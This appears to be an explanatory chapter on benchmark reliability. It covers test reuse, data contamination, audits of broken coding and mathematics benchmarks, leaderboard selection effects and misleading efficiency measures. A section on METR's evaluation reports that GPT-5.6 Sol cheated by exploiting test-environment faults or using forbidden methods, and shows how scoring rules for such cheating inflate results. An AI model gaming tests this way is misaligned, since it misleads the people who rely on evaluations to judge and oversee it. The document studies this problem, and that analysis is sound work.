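Every model did worse on the new images, and chance accounts for only about one point of the drop. But the ranking hardly changed. If reusing the old test had caused the drops, later models, tuned over more rounds on that test, should have lost more than earlier ones. Instead, the best ImageNet model's lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points on the old test to 28.2 on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the researchers' progress was real and that the new images were slightly harder.

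The best models drop less partly because the same increase in difficulty takes fewer percentage points off a score near 100%, such as 98%. Converting each accuracy to a position on a bell curve corrects for this. On CIFAR-10, cuda-convnet and the best model then both fall by about 0.45 standard deviations. On ImageNet, the best model falls slightly further than AlexNet (0.36 against 0.31). The corrected figures still give little sign that tuning had inflated the later models' scores, though they can't rule out inflation that all the models share.

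Recht and colleagues could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate images. They judged an image's difficulty by its *selection frequency*, the share of workers who agreed that it belonged to its class. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) argues that this measurement may have biased the new test, because a few workers' answers give only a noisy estimate of the true share. This is regressional failure in how a test is built. If the candidate pool is harder than the original dataset, images chosen for a high measured frequency will on average have a lower true frequency.

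### How much harm reuse does

Theory had suggested that reusing test questions could inflate scores much more. With *n* test questions and *k* models fixed in advance, luck inflates the best score by an amount that grows roughly as √(log *k* / *n*). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the error can grow as √(*k*/*n*) if developers design each model after seeing earlier scores. For 1,000 models and 10,000 questions, these formulas give about 3 points and 32 points, ignoring constant factors.

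Someone can raise a test score without any knowledge of the subject by submitting many sets of random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeping the sets that score slightly above 50%, and combining them by majority vote. The combined answers score well on that test, but the same method does no better than guessing on other questions.

Competitions on the machine learning platform Kaggle allow a direct test of how much reusing a test set inflates scores. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public part, which determines the scores competitors see during the competition, and a private part, which determines the winner. Because the split is random, neither part is systematically harder, and a gap between the two scores mostly reflects reuse of the public part or chance. The textbook chapter *Datasets* describes a similar split in the Netflix Prize of 2006 to 2009.

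*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 of these competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 scored by accuracy, public and private scores nearly always rose together. Even among the top tenth of submissions, public scores were typically inflated by less than one point, if at all. The exceptions had unusual tests, such as one with only 90 public questions, one based on brain recordings from seven people, and one whose split wasn't properly random.

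Some of the gaps were too large to be due to chance. In the largest competitions, this was more common among the top submissions than among each team's first attempts, as would be expected from reuse of the test set. Roelofs and colleagues caution that their chance model treats submissions as independent, although many competitors use the same software. With test sets this large, a gap can also be statistically significant but too small to matter.

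*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reuse often causes significant overfitting, pointing to particular competitions and discussions on Kaggle's blog. The later systematic count is stronger evidence than those examples.

Later work suggests why the worst case is rare. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points out that successive models make many of the same mistakes, so testing a thousand of them gives far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky high score. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) identifies having many possible answers as another protection, which would help on ImageNet with its 1,000 classes.

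Reusing a test does more harm when data are scarce or the test is a single small split. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied automatic searches for the best training settings. In about 40% of runs, the search ended with a setting that did worse on new data than one it had already tried. Scoring each setting on many different splits of the data substantially reduced the problem.

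In the image and Kaggle retests, the scores continued to rank models well even though thousands of people had competed to raise them. This is strong evidence against the simple claim that a measure fails once people target it. The theorems described earlier help to explain the result, because the error people exploit when they reuse a test comes from sampling luck, which has a thin tail and shrinks as the test grows. But the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag could still pass such a retest if the new photographs had the tag too.

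### New school mathematics problems

Kaggle competitors never see the test answers, but a language model's web training data may include a benchmark's questions together with their answers. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced GSM1k, a new version of the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems. People wrote all 1,205 of its problems without help from language models.

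The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other workers solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. They then selected problems so that the size of the answers matched that in GSM8K.

They checked the match in three ways:

1. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
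2. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. With so few people, this difference could easily be chance.
3. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, scored about the same on both sets. This is a weak check, since the largest version of one of them, GPT-2, solved less than 1% of either set.

Zhang and colleagues tested each model with two prompts. The standard one contains five worked examples from GSM8K's training set, and the other uses examples from elsewhere.

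| Model | GSM8K, standard prompt | GSM1k, standard prompt | Drop, standard prompt | Drop, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium 128k | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.1 | 55.7 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 79.2 | 79.3 | −0.1 | 1.2 |
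| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

The largest drop was 8 points. Zhang and colleagues found consistent drops in the Phi and Mistral families and weaker signs of drops in several others, while the best models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, hardly dropped. They say these trends hold for both prompts, but many of the drops shrink considerably with the other prompt, and Phi-3 Medium's disappears. Part of the advantage on GSM8K may therefore depend on the prompt containing examples in GSM8K's format.

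Even the models whose scores dropped sharply could solve new problems. Phi-2 answered half of GSM1k correctly, so its GSM8K score overstated its ability to solve such problems but partly reflected it.

#### Separating difficulty from inflation

Math-Shepherd and Gemini Pro, two of the models in the table, had similar scores on the old questions. If the new questions were simply harder, both scores should have dropped by a similar amount. Gemini Pro gained 0.1 points, while Math-Shepherd lost 7.2. Difficulty therefore explains little or none of Math-Shepherd's drop, and the difference of about 7.3 points is specific to that model. The margin of error is about 4 points either way.

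If Gemini Pro's old score was inflated, the new questions must be easier than they look, and Math-Shepherd's inflation is larger than 7.3 points. The calculation assumes that a change in difficulty would affect both models equally, which may not be true of a small specialist model and a large general one. Math-Shepherd also has one of the largest gaps among about 60 models, so luck probably contributed to it.

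The 7.3 points could come from contamination or from something else that favours the old questions. To look for contamination, Zhang and colleagues calculated how probable each model made the text of the GSM8K test, since models usually assign a higher probability to text they have trained on. Models with larger drops tended to assign it a higher probability, but the correlation was only 0.36. (The paper also gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would mean a stronger link.)

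Several models did not fit the trend. Math-Shepherd gave the test a fairly low probability, and the researchers suspect that its reward model passed on information about correct solutions. The developers of the Llemma models had found a few GSM8K problems in their training data, yet the models' scores barely dropped. Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination is probably only part of the explanation. Developers may also collect training data that resemble a benchmark, or keep whichever version of a model scores best on it.

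#### Why the best models may show no drop

A strong model gains little from a leak. Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of the questions unaided and has memorised the answers to a share *c*, spread evenly over easy and hard questions. Its score rises by

*c* × (1 − *a*),

because memory helps only where the model would otherwise fail. With a fifth of the answers memorised, a model that can solve 50% gains 10 points, and one that can solve 93% gains 1.4. GPT-4o's small drop is therefore compatible with a considerable leak.

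Zhang and colleagues favour a similar explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of an inflated score, and they think it unlikely that the company kept test questions out of the training data for its largest model alone.

### Training on the test task

A model can also score higher because it was trained on the kind of question a test uses, even if it never saw the test's own questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Developers may add question-and-answer examples to the training data, or choose the data by their effect on benchmark scores. A retest like GSM1k can't detect this, because training on school mathematics problems helps equally on old and new ones.

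The researchers compared 56 base models, meaning models without the later training that produces an assistant. They described each model's accuracy *A* by

*A* = α × max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + θ*N* + *r*,

where *C* is the computation used in training, *c*ₑ the level at which models begin to do better than chance, and *r* the accuracy of guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ measures how far newer models lead older ones that used the same computation. The lead was 7 points on MMLU, the test of knowledge across many subjects, and 19 points on GSM8K.

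The researchers corrected for this by training all 56 models on the same data before each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead fell to half a point on both tests, which is not statistically significant. When the researchers gave this training to only some of the older models, those models gained a lead of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, which disappeared once every model had received it.

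Another experiment changed the format of the questions but not their content. ARC, a test of school science, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, usually score a model by which answer it rates as the most probable continuation of the text. In this format, newer models had no significant lead over older ones. When the researchers listed the answers as lettered options, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Removing the lettered options from MMLU almost eliminated the newer models' lead on that test. This suggests that the newer models were mainly better at multiple-choice tests. Memorised questions could hardly explain the results, because the questions were the same in both formats.

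Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the test is for. If MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge, practice with lettered options raises the score without adding knowledge. But someone who wants a model to answer questions benefits if it has learned how to do so. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this preparation to athletes' training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and don't treat it as misconduct.

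The correction compares how well models do after the same preparation, which is narrower than what the original ranking measures. This comparison is useful to developers who will train a base model further anyway. But it removes any advantage that the preparation can supply, even if newer models gained it from better general training data. Comparing models at equal computation also leaves out a practical gain. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which is almost nine times its size, and is much cheaper to run.

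### Leaks that exact matching misses

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for runs of words that also occur in a benchmark. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a search for any eight consecutive words or word pieces that appear in both. In the part of the data with the most matches, 0.026% of documents matched. According to the report, this method can't find paraphrased or translated questions.

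A test might include the question "A baker sells 12 loaves for $3 each and spends $10 on flour. How much money is left?" A web page might contain the question "How much does a baker have left after selling a dozen loaves at three dollars apiece and paying ten for flour?" The two questions have the same answer but share no run of eight words.

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) showed that, in an extreme case of such leaks, models trained on reworded test questions reached the level of GPT-4, then the leading model, on MMLU, GSM8K and a programming test. Checking for leaks by matching words also produces false positives, because different multiple-choice questions can have identical lists of answers.

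*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched the training data of Olmo, a language model, for passages with the same meaning as benchmark questions. All of the training datasets contained equivalents of problems from MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Standard methods of removing contamination caught few of the equivalents the study confirmed.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how the developers searched the data from the later stages of training for texts close in meaning to test questions, then checked whether each one gave away a question, its answer or the method of solving it. They removed 20,671 examples, which made up only about 0.09% of the data but matched 6.0% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks they checked. If a model had memorised all of those questions and would otherwise have failed half of them, its score over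 the whole set would rise by 3 percentage points. The developers add that contamination can make the final model worse, because they use the same benchmarks to decide which version to keep.

*MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents a collection of web text translated into 36 languages, warns that translated test questions can escape text matching and still inflate scores. Its developers removed benchmark matches from the English text for their own experiments but not from the collection they released. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that fragments of solutions, online discussions and the outputs of other models can hint at an answer even after developers have deleted the question.

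These searches show that leaks remain common, but not how many points they add to a current model's score. GSM1k measured the effect on scores, but only for models from 2024 or earlier, so the small drops it found are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

### Questions newer than the model

Developers can keep most test questions from leaking into training data by renewing a benchmark with questions written after a model's training data ended. A new question may still resemble an old one, and the latest questions may also be harder. Comparing models with different cut-off dates helps to separate the effect of leaks from that of difficulty. If one model's data end in March and another's in September, harder questions in June will lower both models' scores. If earlier scores depended on leaks, the first model's score will drop on the June questions, but the second's will not drop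 until the questions date from after September.

Another way to renew a test is to write each question as a program that inserts new numbers each time it runs. Zhang and colleagues note that this produces only variations on the same problems, so a model that has learned the solution to one version may solve them all.

GSM1k's creators kept its questions private, although they had to send them to the companies whose models they tested. They held back some extra problems in case the others leaked, and promised to publish the whole set by June 2025. Once it is public, developers training newer models have to keep GSM1k out of their data, just as they do GSM8K.

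## Audits of benchmarks and leaderboards

A retest on fresh questions can miss a fault in how a benchmark is built or scored, because the new questions are built and scored the same way. If the scoring program rejects some correct answers, it will do so on the new set too, and a model's two scores will be similar. To find such faults, auditors have to read the questions, check the scoring and find out which models developers chose to submit.

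### Programming tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source projects and is based on a reported fault that a developer later fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to correct the code. Its changes must then pass all of a set of hidden tests, which check that the fault is gone and that the rest of the software still works.

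In 2024, OpenAI had software experts review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated whether the models or the problems were causing the remaining failures. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

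They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description left open. One test looks for a function with a particular name that the description never mentions, so a working solution fails if it uses another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't part of the described task. In one case, the developer had fixed three bugs at once and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

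The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the best models had almost reached it.

The audit provides little evidence about the other 362 problems, which OpenAI left out because o3 usually solved them. Problems with overly lenient tests would mostly be in this group, since models pass those tests. Because OpenAI looked only at failures, it was bound to find mainly faults that lower scores.

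#### How a faulty test rewards memory

A model that saw the developer's fix during training may have memorized the name that the tests require. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems it considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these problems require a parameter that the description doesn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

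Suppose two models can each write a correct fix for 90% of the problems, so both pass about 376 of the 418 problems without known faults. One has no memory of the original fixes, fails all 82 faulty problems and scores 75.2%. The other remembers the hidden details for half of the faulty problems, passes about 37 of those and scores 82.6%. Its score is more than seven points higher, although the models are equally good at repairing software.

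Leaked answers add little to a strong model's score when the questions are sound, but they can add more when faulty tests require a detail that the question leaves out and that even a strong model can't work out.

OpenAI searched more widely for leaks by using one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the benchmark. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact problem details for some problems. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data, and it stopped reporting scores on it.

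The published examples show that leaks occurred, but OpenAI does not report how often they occurred or estimate how many points they added. The 31 near-impossible problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score rose in six months. However, some of the successes on these problems may have been good guesses, because a capable model can sometimes infer a name from the surrounding code.

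### The recommended replacement

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of these tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then inspected each flagged task repeatedly, running the tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks (27.4% of the total) were broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts would miss any broken tasks among them.

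Besides strict tests and vague descriptions, the reviewers found misleading descriptions and tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Weak tests were the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agents.

The broken tasks cannot all have been impossible, because the best score is too high. At 80.3%, the model passed 587 tasks, but only 531 are sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or 105 by the engineers' count. Weak tests can explain about 30 of these, or 69 by the engineers' count. To pass the rest, the model must have inferred the missing detail, remembered it or found it somewhere. The score is therefore too low in some places and too high in others, and simply adding back the broken tasks cannot correct it.

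OpenAI attributes the problem to the source of the tasks. A developer who fixes a fault writes tests to confirm that particular fix, often after a long discussion with colleagues. The tests were not designed to accept every correct solution.

#### Who checked the audits

OpenAI hired engineers for both audits but describes no outside check of either. The company also competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. However, it was criticising a benchmark it had helped to build and its own recommendation.

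*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit in which one person checked the whole benchmark and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly strict tests. Excluding tasks with weak tests, which a model can still pass, lowers OpenAI's two counts to about 23% and 25%. The three estimates are then fairly close, though a single person's audit is a rough check. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records.

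### Wrong answers in a mathematics benchmark

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, from the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Mathematicians checked every problem before it was included, but when Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed again, about 1 in 20 needed correction.

That estimate proved far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version appeared on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350. The reviewers in the second review probably missed errors because checking an answer properly means solving the problem again. That review used a random sample, so unlucky sampling is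 unlikely to explain a gap this large.

If all these errors had made the recorded answers wrong, a model that solved every problem would have scored about 58%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose on the corrected version and that the ranking of models stayed similar. A wrong recorded answer lowers the score of every model that solves the problem, so it affects scores more than rankings. Scores also changed more than rankings on the rebuilt image tests.

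AI assistance could bias a correction like this one. If reviewers focus on problems where strong models disagree with the recorded answer, they will find the errors that lowered those models' scores and overlook wrong answers that the models also give. Epoch carried out the correction itself and describes no outside check. It discloses that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it.

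### Picking the best of many private entries

Even with sound questions and fair scoring, a published score can mislead if the developer chose it from many. This possibility led to a dispute over Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site estimates a strength π for each model from these votes, such that model *i* beats model *j* with probability

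π_*i* / (π_*i* + π_*j*).

It then converts the strengths to a scale like the one used for chess ratings. A lead of 20 points corresponds to winning about 53% of the votes, excluding ties.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from 2 million of these comparisons and found that some companies had tested many versions of a model under false names, with no obligation to publish the results. Meta had 27 such versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. They found none from academic laboratories. According to the later conference version of the paper, Meta then made one model public, and it took second place.

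#### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose Meta's 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring version would appear about 20 points better than it was by chance alone. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of versions and for a smaller standard error.

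| Equally good versions tested | Average excess, standard error 10 | Average excess, standard error 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

This is the regressional failure described at the start. If the versions also differ in true quality, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 scores about 28 points above average, and half of that lead is due to luck.

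Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the site itself by submitting two identical copies of one of their models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. In a second trial, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

#### The platform's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, since a gap of 17 points is unremarkable when the margins are about 20 points either way. But a company that publishes only its best result benefits from noise of this size, knowingly or not, so the observation doesn't answer the criticism.

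LMArena, which runs the site, makes a stronger case about the size of the effect. It estimates that a company gains about 11 points by testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes, which matches the last row of the table for a standard error of 5. Singh and colleagues had published a much larger figure from a simulation, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary and about 50 points from 20 in the main text. These gains would require the versions' scores to have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points respectively. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, and the simulation can't show how large the gain was in practice.

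The platform also argues that the excess disappears as people vote on the released model. If the site pools old and new votes, an excess of 20 points falls to 10 once the model has as many new votes as old ones, and to 2 once it has nine times as many. Readers who check the ranking on release day still see most of the excess. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Under the current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies can still test multiple private versions, and Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public model.

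The two sides also disagree about whether LMArena's testing policy was fair. LMArena says the policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many model versions as the system could handle. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on it.

Collecting new votes on a model can correct for a lucky score, but it doesn't show that voters prefer the better model. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from the voting platform saying that Meta should have made clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The platform then added the version that people could download. More votes on the experimental entry would have made its score more precise, but most users never had that model.

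#### Retired models and changing questions

Singh and colleagues describe another fault, which doesn't depend on private testing. Users' prompts change over time. Russian prompts, for instance, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. By the researchers' count, the site had also almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models. A retired model keeps a score based on old prompts, and that score still affects the estimates for the models it once faced.

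The researchers simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task. When the tasks shifted and one model was removed halfway, the final ranking changed, even among the three that remained. The simulation shows that such errors are possible, but not how many real rankings were wrong, because the researchers chose the win rates themselves.

### One model, three time horizons

A score can depend on a decision by the scorer even when the questions and answers stay the same. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task it can complete half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model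 exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person two days. It solves three legitimately, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating counts as failure, 50% if the scorer drops those attempts, and 70% if they count as success. Two days is therefore beyond the model's horizon under the first rule, equal to it under the second and well within it under the third. Because long tasks are scarce, a few such scoring decisions can change the whole estimate.

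None of the three rules for scoring cheating measures ability cleanly. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success mixes skill at software with skill at finding holes in the test. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would count as success under all three rules.

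METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had supplied, and judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

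### One model, two memories

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. A model must work out the rules by playing, and it scores higher if it needs few actions compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model in September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the *harness*, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software around a model that controls its tools and memory.

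ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, gives every model the same minimal Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six settings that control how much the model reasons.

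| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures are the best in their columns and come from different settings. At the maximum setting, the figures are 62.7% and 98.6%. Picking the best of six results makes little difference, because all the results in the right-hand column are within about three points of each other. The columns differ by more than 35 points in every row.

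OpenAI had already argued for the change in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI considers its own harness closer to real use because it trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them with that feature turned on.

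The higher score isn't gaming if the benchmark is meant to measure what a customer can do with the product, because the customer gets the same memory. But ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a way to compare companies' models under equal conditions, and also thinks a truly general system should cope with a minimal interface. Comparing one model's adapter score with another's standard score would partly measure the difference between the harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 99.9% score, while ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels.

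People can solve all of these games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set because the score penalises extra moves. A score of 100% would therefore be well above the human average, by that estimate.

### Whether the tasks represent the ability

Even if an audit finds that a benchmark's questions are sound, its entries honest and its scoring rule clear, the benchmark could still measure something other than the ability it is named for. Psychologists and social scientists use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on LLM benchmarks from leading conferences. They warn that a weak link between the tasks and the claimed ability can make a high score irrelevant or misleading, and that the error can then affect research priorities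 and policy. They ask designers of new benchmarks to establish that link and report how they did so, and they provide a checklist.

SWE-bench is presented as a measure of the ability to repair software, on the assumption that a repair is correct if and only if it passes the tests. The audits found incorrect repairs that passed and correct repairs that failed. A designer who had to defend that assumption in writing might have noticed that developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix.

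*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two more formal checks to 56 benchmarks. *Convergent validity* requires different measures of the same ability to agree, while *discriminant validity* requires that measures of different abilities not agree too closely. For example, a programming benchmark would fail the second check if a model's score depended strongly on how well it could recite the history of the 12 projects.

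Once developers optimise for one measure, its agreement with another needs rechecking, as an experiment by Singh and colleagues shows. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, drawing 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Chatbot Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with another model as judge. As the share of Arena data increased, the win rate against a standard opponent rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on the knowledge test MMLU did not improve, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

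If ArenaHard and MMLU both measured general quality, both scores should have risen. MMLU isn't meant to measure how well a model answers open-ended prompts, so some of the improvement may be real but outside its scope. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses no human votes and therefore doesn't measure gains on the site itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with those from human votes, but that correlation may not hold for models trained on the site's prompts.

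## Studies of efficiency measures and claimed speed-ups

Developers also rank models and programs by how much time, memory or computation they need. Researchers often report a figure that is easier to obtain than the one they care about, and two such figures can rank the same models in opposite orders. Even a direct measurement of time can mislead if the faster program is compared with a needlessly slow one or leaves out part of the work.

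### Common measures of cost

Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, examined the measures that researchers use most, including these:

- The *number of parameters* indicates how much memory the model itself takes up.
- *FLOPs* count the arithmetic operations needed to process an input. Researchers usually calculate this number from the model's design instead of measuring it.
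- *Throughput* is the number of examples or tokens that the model processes per second.
- *Latency* is the time from giving the model an input to getting the output.
- *Peak memory* is the most memory that the computation occupies at any moment.

A model that processes a batch of 100 examples in one second has a throughput of 100 examples per second and a latency of one second. Throughput matters more to a company that processes documents overnight, and latency matters more to a person waiting for a voice assistant to reply.

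Dehghani and colleagues showed that these measures do not rise and fall together for several common designs. Researchers often assume that they do, and report only one or two of them.

### Rankings that reverse

Suppose each layer of a model has 10 million parameters, and each parameter in use takes two operations per token. The table compares three ways to build a model that passes each token through 12 layers.

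| Design | Parameters | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve different layers | 120 million | 240 million |
| One layer used twelve times | 10 million | 240 million |
| Eight versions of each of twelve layers, with one version used per token | 960 million | 240 million |

The model with one repeated layer has 96 times fewer parameters than the model with eight versions of each layer, but both do the same amount of arithmetic. Neither parameter count nor amount of arithmetic measures how good a model's answers are.

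Dehghani and colleagues compared the quality that models reached for a given parameter count, number of FLOPs or speed. The Universal Transformer, which reuses its layers, looked efficient by parameter count but inefficient by FLOPs. The Switch Transformer, which sends each token to one of many alternative blocks, looked poor by parameter count but did very well on FLOPs and speed. A researcher who reports only the favourable measure can make either design look efficient, perhaps without realising it. Many researchers match parameter counts to make comparisons fair, but one model may still be much slower than the other.

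The memory saved by reusing layers also depends on when it is measured. A finished model that repeats one layer twelve times needs little memory, but during training the computer has to store the intermediate results of all twelve passes, which take up as much space as those of twelve different layers.

FLOPs can be a misleading measure of speed for *sparse* models too. Setting most of the weights to zero can reduce theoretical FLOPs by several orders of magnitude, because the computer could skip every multiplication by zero. The actual gain in speed is much smaller, because current hardware works best on solid blocks of numbers and fetching a number from memory takes far longer than multiplying it.

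Measuring speed directly avoids these errors but introduces others. Speed depends on the hardware, the software and the skill of the programmer, so a new design may look faster only because somebody programmed it better.

### Fewer operations but the same delay

*The Framework Tax* (Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) investigates why models designed to need fewer operations often don't respond faster. Researchers usually run their models with a *framework* such as PyTorch, a software package that sends operations one by one to the GPU, the chip that does the arithmetic. Sending an operation takes a fixed amount of time, however small the operation. If the GPU finishes each operation before the next one arrives, it spends much of its time waiting.

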